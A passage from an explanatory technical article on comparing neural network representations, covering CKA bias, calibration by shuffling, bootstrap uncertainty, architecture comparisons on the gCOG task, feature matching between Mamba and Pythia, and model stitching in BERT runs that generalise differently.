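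The method assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect. Adding nonlinear terms to the regression hardly improved the fit, but Cui and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in deeper layers. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's similarity matrix instead of the input matrix. This helped to recognise trained pairs in deep blocks, but it removes what earlier layers contributed and eventually leaves nothing that reflects the network's function.

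More fundamentally, the correction can remove structure that the network needs. If photographs of the same animal also have similar pixels, the input matrix resembles the target matrix. If the two were equal, a network that matched the target perfectly would have K = K⁰, so α would be 1 and K′ would be zero everywhere. The correction would also be a mistake when testing the hypothesis that a network handles crowded scenes because it preserves the arrangement of its inputs. To avoid the difficulty, researchers can choose inputs whose similarity is unrelated to their correct answers. If that isn't possible, they can report the scores with and without the correction.

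### Too few inputs for the number of units

CKA rises towards 1 as layers get wider, even if their activations are unrelated random numbers. This happens because the diagonal of each layer's dot-product matrix holds the squared lengths of the activation vectors, which grow in proportion to the number of units, P. The entries off the diagonal are sums of positive and negative terms that partly cancel, so they grow only in proportion to √P. In very wide layers, both matrices are therefore dominated by a nearly constant diagonal. CKA includes the diagonal in its comparison, so this shared pattern raises the score.

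Suppose two layers respond to four inputs, a, b, c and d, and every activation vector has a squared length of 10. In the first layer, the vectors for a and b have a dot product of 1, as do those for c and d, and all other pairs have a dot product of 0. In the second layer, the pairs with a dot product of 1 are a with c and b with d. The two layers group the inputs differently, yet their CKA is 0.99.

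Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend a debiased version of CKA. It sets the diagonal to zero and then centres the other entries as follows:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(n − 2) − Rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Here n is the number of inputs, Rᵢ is the sum of row i, and T is the sum of all entries, both with the diagonal set to zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two resulting matrices. In the example, every row sums to 1 and T is 4, so the formula subtracts 1/3 from each off-diagonal entry, and debiased CKA is −0.5. Four inputs can be divided into pairs in three ways. If the second layer used one of these at random, ordinary CKA would average 0.99 and debiased CKA would average 0.

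An approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives a chance value of P/(P + n + 1) for two layers of P units with independent random activations.

| Units per layer | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Units in real layers are usually correlated, which reduces the bias as if the layer were narrower, but the bias can still be large. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain scans of people who had looked at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were matched to the correct pictures than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled scans and small but positive for matched scans of early visual areas.

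The bias also affects networks that do share some structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the CKA computed from a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as layers get wider, even when their true CKA is, for example, 0.25. Wide architectures can therefore seem more similar to other networks than narrow ones do. RSA largely avoids the problem because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the mean of the remaining entries. In the paper's simulations, the RSA score for unrelated representations stayed near zero at all widths.

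### Searching over many layers

Picking the best-scoring layer favours deep networks, and the advantage grows when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around chance, the best of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

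Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and search by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled data. They shuffle the rows of one network's activations, so that its response to one input sits opposite the other network's response to a different input. The same shuffle applies to every layer of that network, which preserves the relations between its layers. They then recompute the scores for all layer pairs and record the highest. With 200 shuffles and the real result there are 201 values, and the threshold τ for the 5% level is the 191st from the bottom. If T is the real highest score and 1 is the maximum possible, the calibrated score is

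(T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

Suppose a pair of large networks has a highest score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a pair of small ones has 0.55 and 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.36, so the small pair now scores higher. Calibrating the maximum itself is essential, because in simulations with unrelated layers, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score still gave inflated results.

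Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in a 2024 paper. The hypothesis is that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. They used 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, all from 2023 or earlier. For each measure, the table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its highest similarity to a vision model. "Shared neighbours" is the proportion of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two layers have in common. The Procrustes row uses a version of the distance converted into a similarity and covers only 48 pairings.

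| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

More capable language models still matched vision models more closely on which inputs are neighbours. The corresponding trend in CKA largely disappeared, which suggests that it came mostly from model size. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, so correcting for width was not enough. All 204 pairings were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

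Shuffling tests whether two representations are related but doesn't show why. If both networks only preserve the similarities among the input photographs, shuffling destroys that agreement too, so the real score still exceeds the shuffled scores. Calibrating against shuffled scores therefore doesn't replace the correction for input similarity or the untrained baseline.

The guarantee also requires inputs to be interchangeable when the representations are unrelated. Several photographs of the same object, or successive frames of a video, don't meet this requirement. For such inputs, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles, for example to inputs within the same group. In a study of generalisation, shuffling only among inputs with the same correct answer would test whether two networks' representations are similar in ways that the correct answers don't explain.

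### Uncertainty over inputs and training seeds

A similarity matrix for 800 inputs has 319,600 distinct off-diagonal entries, but they are not independent. Each input contributes to 799 of them, so one unusual input can shift all of those together. The entries also constrain one another, because if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a cannot be far from c. Under a standard significance test that assumes independence, an RSA score would have a standard error of about 0.0018, and even a negligible score of 0.01 would appear to be more than five standard errors above zero.

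Resampling inputs instead of entries solves this. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) uses a bootstrap, which draws n inputs at random from the original n and allows repeats. The researcher rebuilds both matrices from the drawn inputs, computes the score, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error. In this case, about 400 of the 319,600 entries will compare an input with a copy of itself. The researcher must exclude these entries because they show perfect similarity in both matrices and would create false agreement.

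Resampling inputs cannot show how the result would change with a new training run. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks of each of two small architectures, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In one architecture, all ten had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%, yet the squared correlation between their matrices in late layers averaged only 44%, compared with 71% in the other architecture. They conclude that researchers should study groups of networks. In the experiment by Notaro and colleagues, the seed accounted for 57% to 69% of the variance in the representational measures. A researcher who trains only one network per architecture could easily mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between architectures.

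Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. The bootstrap should therefore resample networks rather than pairs. If the analysis subtracts an untrained baseline, each resampled network should keep the baseline computed from its own starting weights.

To cover both sources of uncertainty, it is tempting to resample inputs and seeds together and use the variance of the results. Schütt and colleagues show that this overestimates the variance. They worked with people and pictures in brain experiments, but seeds can take the place of people. Part of the variance comes from particular combinations, such as a seed that does unusually well on certain inputs. Resampling only seeds or only inputs already includes this part once, and resampling both includes it three times. The corrected variance is approximately

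V = 2(V_seeds + V_inputs) − V_both,

where the subscripts name what the researcher resampled. If the three estimates are 0.0009, 0.0004 and 0.0016, then V is 0.0010, and the standard error is 0.032 instead of 0.040. Because the estimate can be unstable, Schütt and colleagues keep it between the larger of the two single-factor variances and V_both.

When comparing two architectures, the researcher should use each resampled set of inputs for both, because an unusual set may raise or lower both scores together. The researcher should resample the seeds separately for each architecture, because the third training run of one has no particular connection to the third run of the other.

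## Comparing networks with different architectures

Ito and colleagues, whose task supplied many of the examples so far, trained six architectures on the same questions, measured how each generalised, and then used similarity matrices to look for an explanation.

### The gCOG task

The task is called gCOG, short for Generic COG, after the older task it is based on. Each scene is a 10 by 10 grid of coloured letters. A basic question combines one of eight operators with one of 26 letters and one of 10 colours, giving 2,080 possible questions.

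| Operator | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exist | Is there a red a? | True, false |
| Get Color | What colour is the a? | 10 colours |
| Get Shape | Which letter is red? | 26 letters |
| Get Location | Where is the red a? | 100 grid cells |
| Sum Even, Sum Odd | Is the sum of the red a's coordinates even (or odd)? | True, false |
| Product Even, Product Odd | Is the product of the red a's coordinates even (or odd)? | True, false |

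Together these make up the task's 138 possible answers. The program builds each scene around its question so that only one answer is right. If the question asks for the colour of the a, for instance, the scene contains only one a.

In the branching questions, a tree of depth three has one basic question as its condition and one in each branch. Only the five true-or-false operators can serve as the condition, so there are about 5.6 billion such trees (5 × 260 × 2,080 × 2,080).

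The networks received the letters and colours as category codes instead of pixels. Ito and colleagues reasoned that a network that cannot generalise with such simple codes is unlikely to do so with images. IBM's *Generic COG (gCOG)*, the code repository for the task, can also generate the scenes as images and the instructions as written language.

### Six ways to combine a question with a scene

Four of the six architectures use attention. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, then averages their values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. In self-attention, all three come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another.

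| Architecture | How it combines the instruction with the scene |
|---|---|
| RNN (recurrent network) | Reads the instruction token by token and receives the whole scene at every step |
| GRU (gated recurrent unit) | Works like the RNN, with gates that control how much of its previous state it keeps |
| Single-stream transformer | Joins the instruction and the scene into one sequence and applies self-attention to it |
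| Dual-stream transformer | Processes them in separate transformers and combines the results only in later feedforward layers |
| Cross-attention transformer | Processes them separately, then uses queries from the instruction and keys and values from the scene |
| Perceiver-like network | Uses a third transformer, whose queries go first to the instruction and then to the scene |

Cross-attention seems well suited to crowded scenes, because a query for "red d" can give the matching cell a high weight and the distractors low ones. In the RNN, every cell feeds the hidden units through fixed weights, so each additional distractor changes the input to those units. But this can't be the full explanation, because self-attention in the single-stream transformer can also match the instruction with individual cells.

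### How the architectures generalised

For the distractor test, Ito and colleagues trained each network on about 54 million samples, all with basic questions and at most five distractors. The cross-attention transformer and the Perceiver-like network did very well on test scenes with 10 to 40 distractors. The GRU and the other two transformers had some success with 10 distractors, but their accuracy dropped markedly at 20.

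The first test of systematic generalisation paired familiar operators with objects they had not appeared with in training. All six architectures scored above 78% (chance was 33%), and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%.

New combinations of operators in trees of depth three were much harder. Every network exceeded 98% on its training data, but the best, the Perceiver-like network, reached only 75.4% on in-distribution tests and 65.7% on new combinations. The cross-attention transformer came second on in-distribution tests, with 59.2%, but the plain RNN came second on new combinations, with 54.1%. Cross-attention alone therefore does not guarantee an advantage in systematic generalisation.

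All the architectures failed the test of productive generalisation. After training on trees of depth one and three, they scored at or below chance on trees of depth five and seven. Encoding the relative positions of tokens instead of their absolute positions did not help, although it had improved productive generalisation in earlier studies.

The single-stream transformer in these comparisons had one attention layer with one head (one set of queries, keys and values). Ito and colleagues also trained versions with up to four layers and eight heads. Adding layers improved both distractor and systematic generalisation, and adding heads helped a little. The largest version did very well on both, so neither kind of generalisation requires cross-attention between separate streams. No version improved on deeper trees.

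### Later results on new combinations and deeper structures

These results date from 2024 and come from small networks, each trained from scratch in under three days on a single graphics processor. Ito and colleagues wrote that they knew of no mechanism in modern transformers that would enable productive generalisation. Later work has found that applying the same layers repeatedly helps.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained "recurrent-depth" transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, to chain facts, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". An ordinary transformer may store the fact about the performer's spouse in an early layer, which it can't return to after working out who the performer is. A recurrent-depth transformer can look up the spouse on its next pass through the same layers.

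In one test of systematic generalisation, 5% of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a chain. An ordinary transformer could not chain these facts, even with eight layers. A four-layer transformer that passed through its layers twice learned to chain them, but only long after it had memorised the training set. The ordinary network's activations contained the intermediate answer (the performer, in the example), but its later layers did not complete the second step.

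Recurrent-depth transformers also followed longer chains than any in training. One trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of 19 if it made more passes at test time. Too many passes made its answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. For a task on graphs, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves bounds on how far such a network can go beyond its training depth and when extra passes become harmful.

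Training on only a few shallow depths, as in gCOG, may still not be enough. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained standard looped transformers on nested expressions of depth one and two. On one task, accuracy fell from 100% at depth two to 10% at depth three and 5% at depth ten. A transformer with specially constructed attention stayed exact at these depths. Reusing layers therefore does not reliably overcome the failure that Ito and colleagues found, although not all neural networks have this limit.

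New combinations remained difficult for image models in 2025. *COGITAO* (2025) presented a benchmark of visual transformations that no model fully solved. When the task was to move an object up, some models moved it right, as in training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found accuracy drops of 27% to 95% on unseen combinations in its basic settings. More training data of the same kind was not enough, but a greater variety of combinations helped. The networks that generalised well had a roughly linear structure, in which each concept adds its own component to the activation vector. A reference matrix built from feature lists could test for this structure in gCOG networks.

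### The similarity analysis

To explain the results on crowded scenes, Ito and colleagues compared each network's cosine matrix (described earlier, covering 800 samples with 40 to 50 distractors) with two reference matrices. The input matrix contained the cosine similarities between the scenes, without the instructions, and the target matrix came from one-hot codes for the answers. They measured the Procrustes distance directly between the similarity matrices, before and after training.

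The cross-attention transformer and the Perceiver-like network aligned most closely with the scenes, and the RNN and GRU aligned least closely. The pattern for the answers was similar. Ito and colleagues conclude that the networks that handled distractors best retained information about both the scene and the answer.

The paper uses "alignment" for the distance A, which is smaller when the match is closer, so "highest alignment" is confusing here. The phrase makes sense only for the relative alignment defined earlier, the untrained distance minus the trained distance. The figure's labels, "greater alignment" and "less alignment", fit this reading. Taking it to mean the largest distance would reverse the finding. The ranking therefore shows which networks moved most towards the references during training, not which ended up closest.

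Agreement with the answers partly duplicates the accuracy scores, because a network that answers correctly must separate different answers in its penultimate layer. Agreement with the scenes may be more informative, because a network can answer correctly without preserving the whole scene.

### What the two reference matrices test

The target matrix is much less detailed than its 138 answers suggest. Suppose that all eight operators are equally common, and that the possible answers to each operator are too. Five operators have true-or-false answers, so "true" and "false" each account for 5/16 of the samples. Each colour accounts for 1/80, each letter for 1/208 and each location for 1/800. The probability that two samples share an answer is the sum of the squared frequencies:

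2 × (5/16)² + 10 × (1/80)² + 26 × (1/208)² + 100 × (1/800)² ≈ 0.198.

About a fifth of the 319,600 pairs, or roughly 63,000, would therefore share an answer. The shared answer would be "true" or "false" in all but about 740 of these pairs.

A layer could match the target matrix closely by grouping only the "true" samples and the "false" samples. For example, it could give all the "true" samples one activation vector, all the "false" samples another, and each remaining sample its own, with all these vectors orthogonal to one another. Its RSA score with the target matrix would be 0.99, and its Procrustes distance would be about 38, compared with 355 for a layer whose 800 activation vectors are all orthogonal. The target matrix therefore mostly tests whether a layer separates "true" from "false". Researchers could test the other answers by computing separate matrices for the questions about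 colours, letters and locations.

The input matrix has a different weakness: random crowded scenes all resemble one another about equally. If each scene contains 45 letters and we compare only which cells are occupied, two scenes share about 20 occupied cells, and their cosine similarity averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Including the letters and colours would change these numbers, but the similarities would still be fairly uniform.

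Suppose every pair of activation vectors in a layer has the same cosine similarity, 0.45. The layer's matrix would not show which scenes are more alike than others, yet its Procrustes distance from the input matrix would be at most about 44. If all the vectors were instead at right angles, the distance would be about 362. The distance therefore depends heavily on the layer's average similarity.

This could explain why the two references gave similar rankings. As in the earlier cat example, training may only have spread the activation vectors apart. A layer whose average similarity fell from 0.9 to 0.5 would move closer to both the input matrix, which averages about 0.45, and the target matrix, which averages about 0.2. Repeating the analysis with RSA scores, which ignore the average level, would help show whether this happened in the gCOG networks.

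### How far the gCOG evidence goes

Six architectures are too few to establish a relationship between alignment and generalisation. If the alignment ranking were random, the two networks with cross-attention would have a 1 in 15 chance of taking the top two places. The second reference matrix adds little independent evidence if average similarity affects both.

Besides cross-attention, the architectures differ in their number of parameters and in the role of their penultimate layers. In the RNN, this layer is the recurrent state. In the single-stream transformer, it follows several feedforward layers, and in the Perceiver-like network, it holds the output of the third transformer. A difference between these layers may have little to do with how the networks handle distractors.

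The deeper single-stream transformers are a better comparison, since they share a basic design but differ in how well they generalise. If retaining the scene matters, the four-layer version should align with the input matrix more closely than the one-layer version. Even that result would only be a correlation, because Ito and colleagues did not alter a representation to see whether generalisation changed. Their analysis gives a reason to suspect that retaining the scene helps with distractors, but it is weak evidence that this is why cross-attention works.

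### Clustering by architectural family

Other comparisons show more clearly that architecture affects similarity scores. In January 2026, *The Triangle of Similarity* reported clusters of image models that appeared with both CKA and a Procrustes measure, so the clusters do not depend on which of the two is used. The study used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which are out of distribution for most of its models.

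This study tests only one type of convolutional network and one type of transformer. The convolutional networks are all versions of ResNet18 and ResNet50. The transformers are all vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat these as tokens. They range from small classifiers to the image-processing part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The result is therefore good evidence of a difference between ResNets and vision transformers, but weaker evidence about convolution and attention in general.

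Being in the same cluster is also weak evidence of similar performance. In the study, removing the smallest 40% of each model's weights often left the CKA between the pruned and original versions above 0.8, while accuracy tended to fall much more sharply, especially in the vision transformers.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry

Networks can also differ in geometry while solving a task in much the same way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), with 30 random seeds for each combination. The activation functions were the rectified linear function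 and tanh, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. Nearly all the combinations learned their tasks well.

In one task, the network receives three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and must remember the latest signal in each, which gives eight possible memories. In comparisons of their activations using SVCCA, the variant of canonical correlation that drops directions with little variance, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. CKA gave similar results.

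The researchers also examined how each network's state changes over time. A fixed point is a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged, or nearly so. If the network returns to it after a small disturbance, the fixed point is stable and can hold a memory. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state towards the correct corner when a new signal arrived.

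The researchers turned each structure into a graph so that they could compare the structures without comparing their shapes. The fixed points were the nodes, and the probabilities of moving between them were the edge weights. To estimate these probabilities, they started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it went. By this measure the architectures were very similar, although their activations had formed separate clusters. The analysis left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10% of all networks), so it somewhat overstates the agreement.

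The second task was to produce a sine wave of a given frequency. Again the activations differed by architecture, while the arrangement of fixed points did not.

The third task gave a less uniform result. The network had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated and ignore the other. All the architectures kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the plain RNN used a single direction of activity, while the gated architectures used many. The arrangement of fixed points also varied with the activation function, so not all the differences were superficial.

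A tanh network trained on a task had a higher average canonical correlation with untrained networks than with a network with rectified linear units trained on the same task. In this case, SVCCA was more sensitive to the activation function than to whether the network could do the task.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution generalisation, so networks with similar fixed points might still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. But their results give us less reason to infer that networks with different geometry perform different computations. Likewise, the matrices for the GRU and the cross-attention transformer in the gCOG study may differ partly because the two networks are built from different components.

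### Comparing individual features

A similarity score also does not show which parts of two representations agree. Some researchers therefore split the representations into features and match these individually. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable kind of token, such as digits or punctuation marks.

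Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (September 2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, applied this method to two language models, Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. Pythia is a transformer, so it can attend to all the earlier tokens in its context, whereas Mamba is a state space model, which compresses them into a fixed-size state. The study aimed to find out whether this bottleneck leads Mamba to learn different features from Pythia.

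The researchers ran Mamba and Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For every Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's 12,288 features aligned strongly with a Pythia feature.

This figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing that range. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means that only about 58% of each feature's activations coincide with the other's. Two unrelated features would score 0.35 by chance if each were active on about 52% of the tokens. Features are usually active much less often, but each match was the best of 32,768 candidates, which raises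 the scores. The researchers did not compute what scores chance would produce, and they describe the threshold as a way to divide the observed data, not an absolute standard.

One Mamba feature responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Another responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capitals in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesise that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. But Mamba's dictionary had fewer than half as many features as Pythia's, which could also cause unrelated patterns to share a feature.

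Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, better-controlled comparison in *Towards Universality*. They compared Mamba with a larger Pythia model trained on the same text, using autoencoder dictionaries of equal size. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the most strongly correlated activations. They repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

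| Where the matching features came from | Average correlation of the best matches |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture thus lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Even retraining the autoencoders left the average well below 1, so much of the mismatch came from the method rather than the models. When the researchers matched individual units instead of features, they found almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia.

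The average still hides a difference between simple and complex features. Features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular suffix or digit. Complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair seemed to concern the same theme. Two models could therefore have a high average but differ in the complex features that a difficult kind of generalisation depends on. Neither study measured generalisation, so they do not show whether this happens.

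Feature matching becomes harder when the designs differ in other ways. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with a dense model, which uses all of them. A single dictionary trained on both models accounted for about 87% of the variance in their activations. It contained far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. According to the paper, the method needs considerable work before it can capture the differences between such models well, and the meaning of the features needs checking.

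Similar features can also be used in different computations. Wang and colleagues examined how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. The mechanism resembled the one known from transformers, except that Mamba often writes the information about a token into its state only when it processes the next token. The researchers traced this delay to a small convolution inside each layer.

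## Comparing networks that share an architecture but generalise differently

In the gCOG study, the networks that performed best on crowded scenes also had different components from the others, so their similarity matrices could have differed for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one architecture many times and comparing the runs that generalise well with those that generalise badly. Corresponding layers then have the same width and perform the same operations, so neither can explain a difference between their representations.

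This design tests only the link from representation to generalisation. It can't show that one architecture generalises better than another because of its representations. But if a similarity score can't be used to distinguish good generalisers from bad ones when the architecture is fixed, there is little reason to trust it when the architecture varies too.

### Memorising and generalising networks

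One way to make networks with the same architecture generalise differently is to train some of them on wrong labels. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five on the same images with a single shared set of shuffled labels. Every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, which the second group could do only by memorising.

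Morcos and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer using projection-weighted CCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis that gives less weight to directions that contribute little to a layer's activations. In the early layers, the networks were equally similar to one another whether they generalised or memorised. The researchers suggest that these layers detect edges and other simple features, which a network needs whatever the labels are. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks differed from one another as much as they differed from the generalising ones, even though they had all learned the same labels.

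A plausible explanation is that there are fewer ways to find a rule that works on new photographs than to memorise a list. The networks' final outputs support this. On the training images, outputs were very similar within each group, but on test images only the generalising networks produced similar outputs.

The result depends partly on the measure. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations did not show the difference. Unweighted CCA showed the same broad pattern, but it did not show the generalising networks becoming more similar in the last two layers.

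The label-randomisation test in the ReSi benchmark, described earlier, extends this comparison to other networks and measures. Klabunde and colleagues used five networks for each level of randomisation and scored how well each measure separated the levels, with 1 being perfect. Projection-weighted CCA scored 0.81 for ResNet18 but only 0.27 for BERT. The BERT score is close to chance, since a random ranking of the pairs of networks would score about 0.44 with two groups of five networks and 0.17 with five groups. The norm of the difference between two similarity matrices, one of the simplest measures in the benchmark, scored 1.00 for ResNet18 and 0.91 for BERT.

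CKA's perfect score for ResNet18 means that it rated memorising networks as more similar to one another than to generalising ones. This is hard to reconcile with one of the findings from 2018. Whether memorising networks have anything in common therefore seems to depend on the network, the measure or the inputs. Morcos and colleagues used training images, whereas ReSi uses held-out ones.

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at several widths. Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between networks was −0.96. They suggested that this distance could predict test accuracy without validation data. But this experiment did not keep the architecture fixed. Width could have increased both similarity and accuracy, in which case the distance might not predict accuracy well among networks of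 the same width.

### One hundred runs of BERT

Networks can also generalise very differently after training on the same data with the same labels. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, each time from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

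The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average.

The researchers then used HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This shortcut fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On examples where all the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs. On the simplest of these, which swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Accuracy was reasonably consistent across runs on the other five main categories of HANS.

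Guessing would score 50%, so even the best runs were not good at this category. But a model that always took the shortcut would score 0%, so the scores still show how strongly each run relied on it.

The two kinds of run also occupy different regions of weight space. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined the networks produced by gradually changing one run's weights into another's. Along a straight line between a run that takes the shortcut and one that doesn't, the error on familiar data rises and then falls. Curved paths avoid this rise, but many of the networks along them do badly on HANS.

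### Model stitching

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where these runs diverge. They took the ten runs that scored best and the ten that scored worst on the word-overlap category of HANS, and compared all 45 pairs within each group and all 100 pairs between the groups.

Besides CKA, they used model stitching, which tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's representation. The researcher runs an input through the first l layers of network f and feeds the result into the layers of network g that come after layer m:

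stitched network = g₍after m₎ ∘ φ ∘ f₍up to l₎.

Here φ is a small connecting layer, which the researcher usually trains with all other weights fixed. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as the originals, the two representations are functionally similar, in the sense that g can use f's activations. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reported that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights can be stitched at any layer with minimal loss of accuracy.

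Brown and colleagues left out the connecting layer and passed the activations unchanged from one network to the other. This would normally fail because the units of two networks do not correspond. But these runs all started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning does not seem to reorder the units.

Stitching the early layers of one run to the later layers of another barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, whichever groups the runs came from. In the last three of BERT's 12 layers, stitching runs from the same group still barely reduced accuracy, but stitching a good generaliser to a bad one reduced it significantly. CKA also distinguished the groups only in these late layers.

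CKA must be lower between the good and bad generalisers than within each group, although the paper's main text states the reverse. Higher CKA means greater similarity, so the main text's version would mean that good generalisers resemble bad ones more than they resemble one another. But the appendix reports that the two groups' features diverge in the late layers, and that distances calculated from CKA place the groups in separate clusters.

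Both methods detected the difference using only MNLI sentences, on which all the runs were about equally accurate, so they could help when no stress test exists yet. But data like the training set can show only that there are two groups, not which generalises better. Brown and colleagues also used HANS scores to choose the runs, and did not test whether stitching or CKA could sort all 100 runs without those scores.

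Stitching with a trained connecting layer is easier to misread. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers could be stitched with high accuracy even when the layers were far apart, provided the first network's layer was the later one. They suspect that the connecting layer produces activations that happen to give the right answers but differ from those the second network normally receives. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) confirms that a connecting layer trained on the task can produce activations far outside the second network's normal range. It also examines training the layer to match the second network's activations directly.

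Successful stitching also doesn't show that two networks rely on the same features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that were compatible even though they had learned different visual cues for the same task. This matters for generalisation because a network that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass will do equally well on images of cows in fields, but not on images of cows on beaches.

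Brown and colleagues' experiment avoids these problems because it has no connecting layer to train. Its weakness is that stitching could fail merely because the two groups encode the same information along different directions. But CKA is unaffected by rotations and still distinguished the groups, so a difference in direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Predicting generalisation from similarity

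A difference between the ten best and the ten worst runs does not tell us how well similarity predicts the performance of an individual run. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this directly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations from networks that differ in some way, such as their random seed.
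2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy on the task of interest as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The reference network has the highest accuracy, so a positive correlation means that networks less similar to it tend to perform worse. The test therefore measures how well similarity to a network that generalises well predicts generalisation. Ding and colleagues made 30,480 comparisons in total using the Procrustes distance, CKA and projection-weighted CCA, but did not test the RSA score.

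One experiment used McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs. The researchers computed the distances from MNLI sentences and used them to try to predict accuracy on the word-overlap category of HANS. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the 12 layers.

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
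| 9 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
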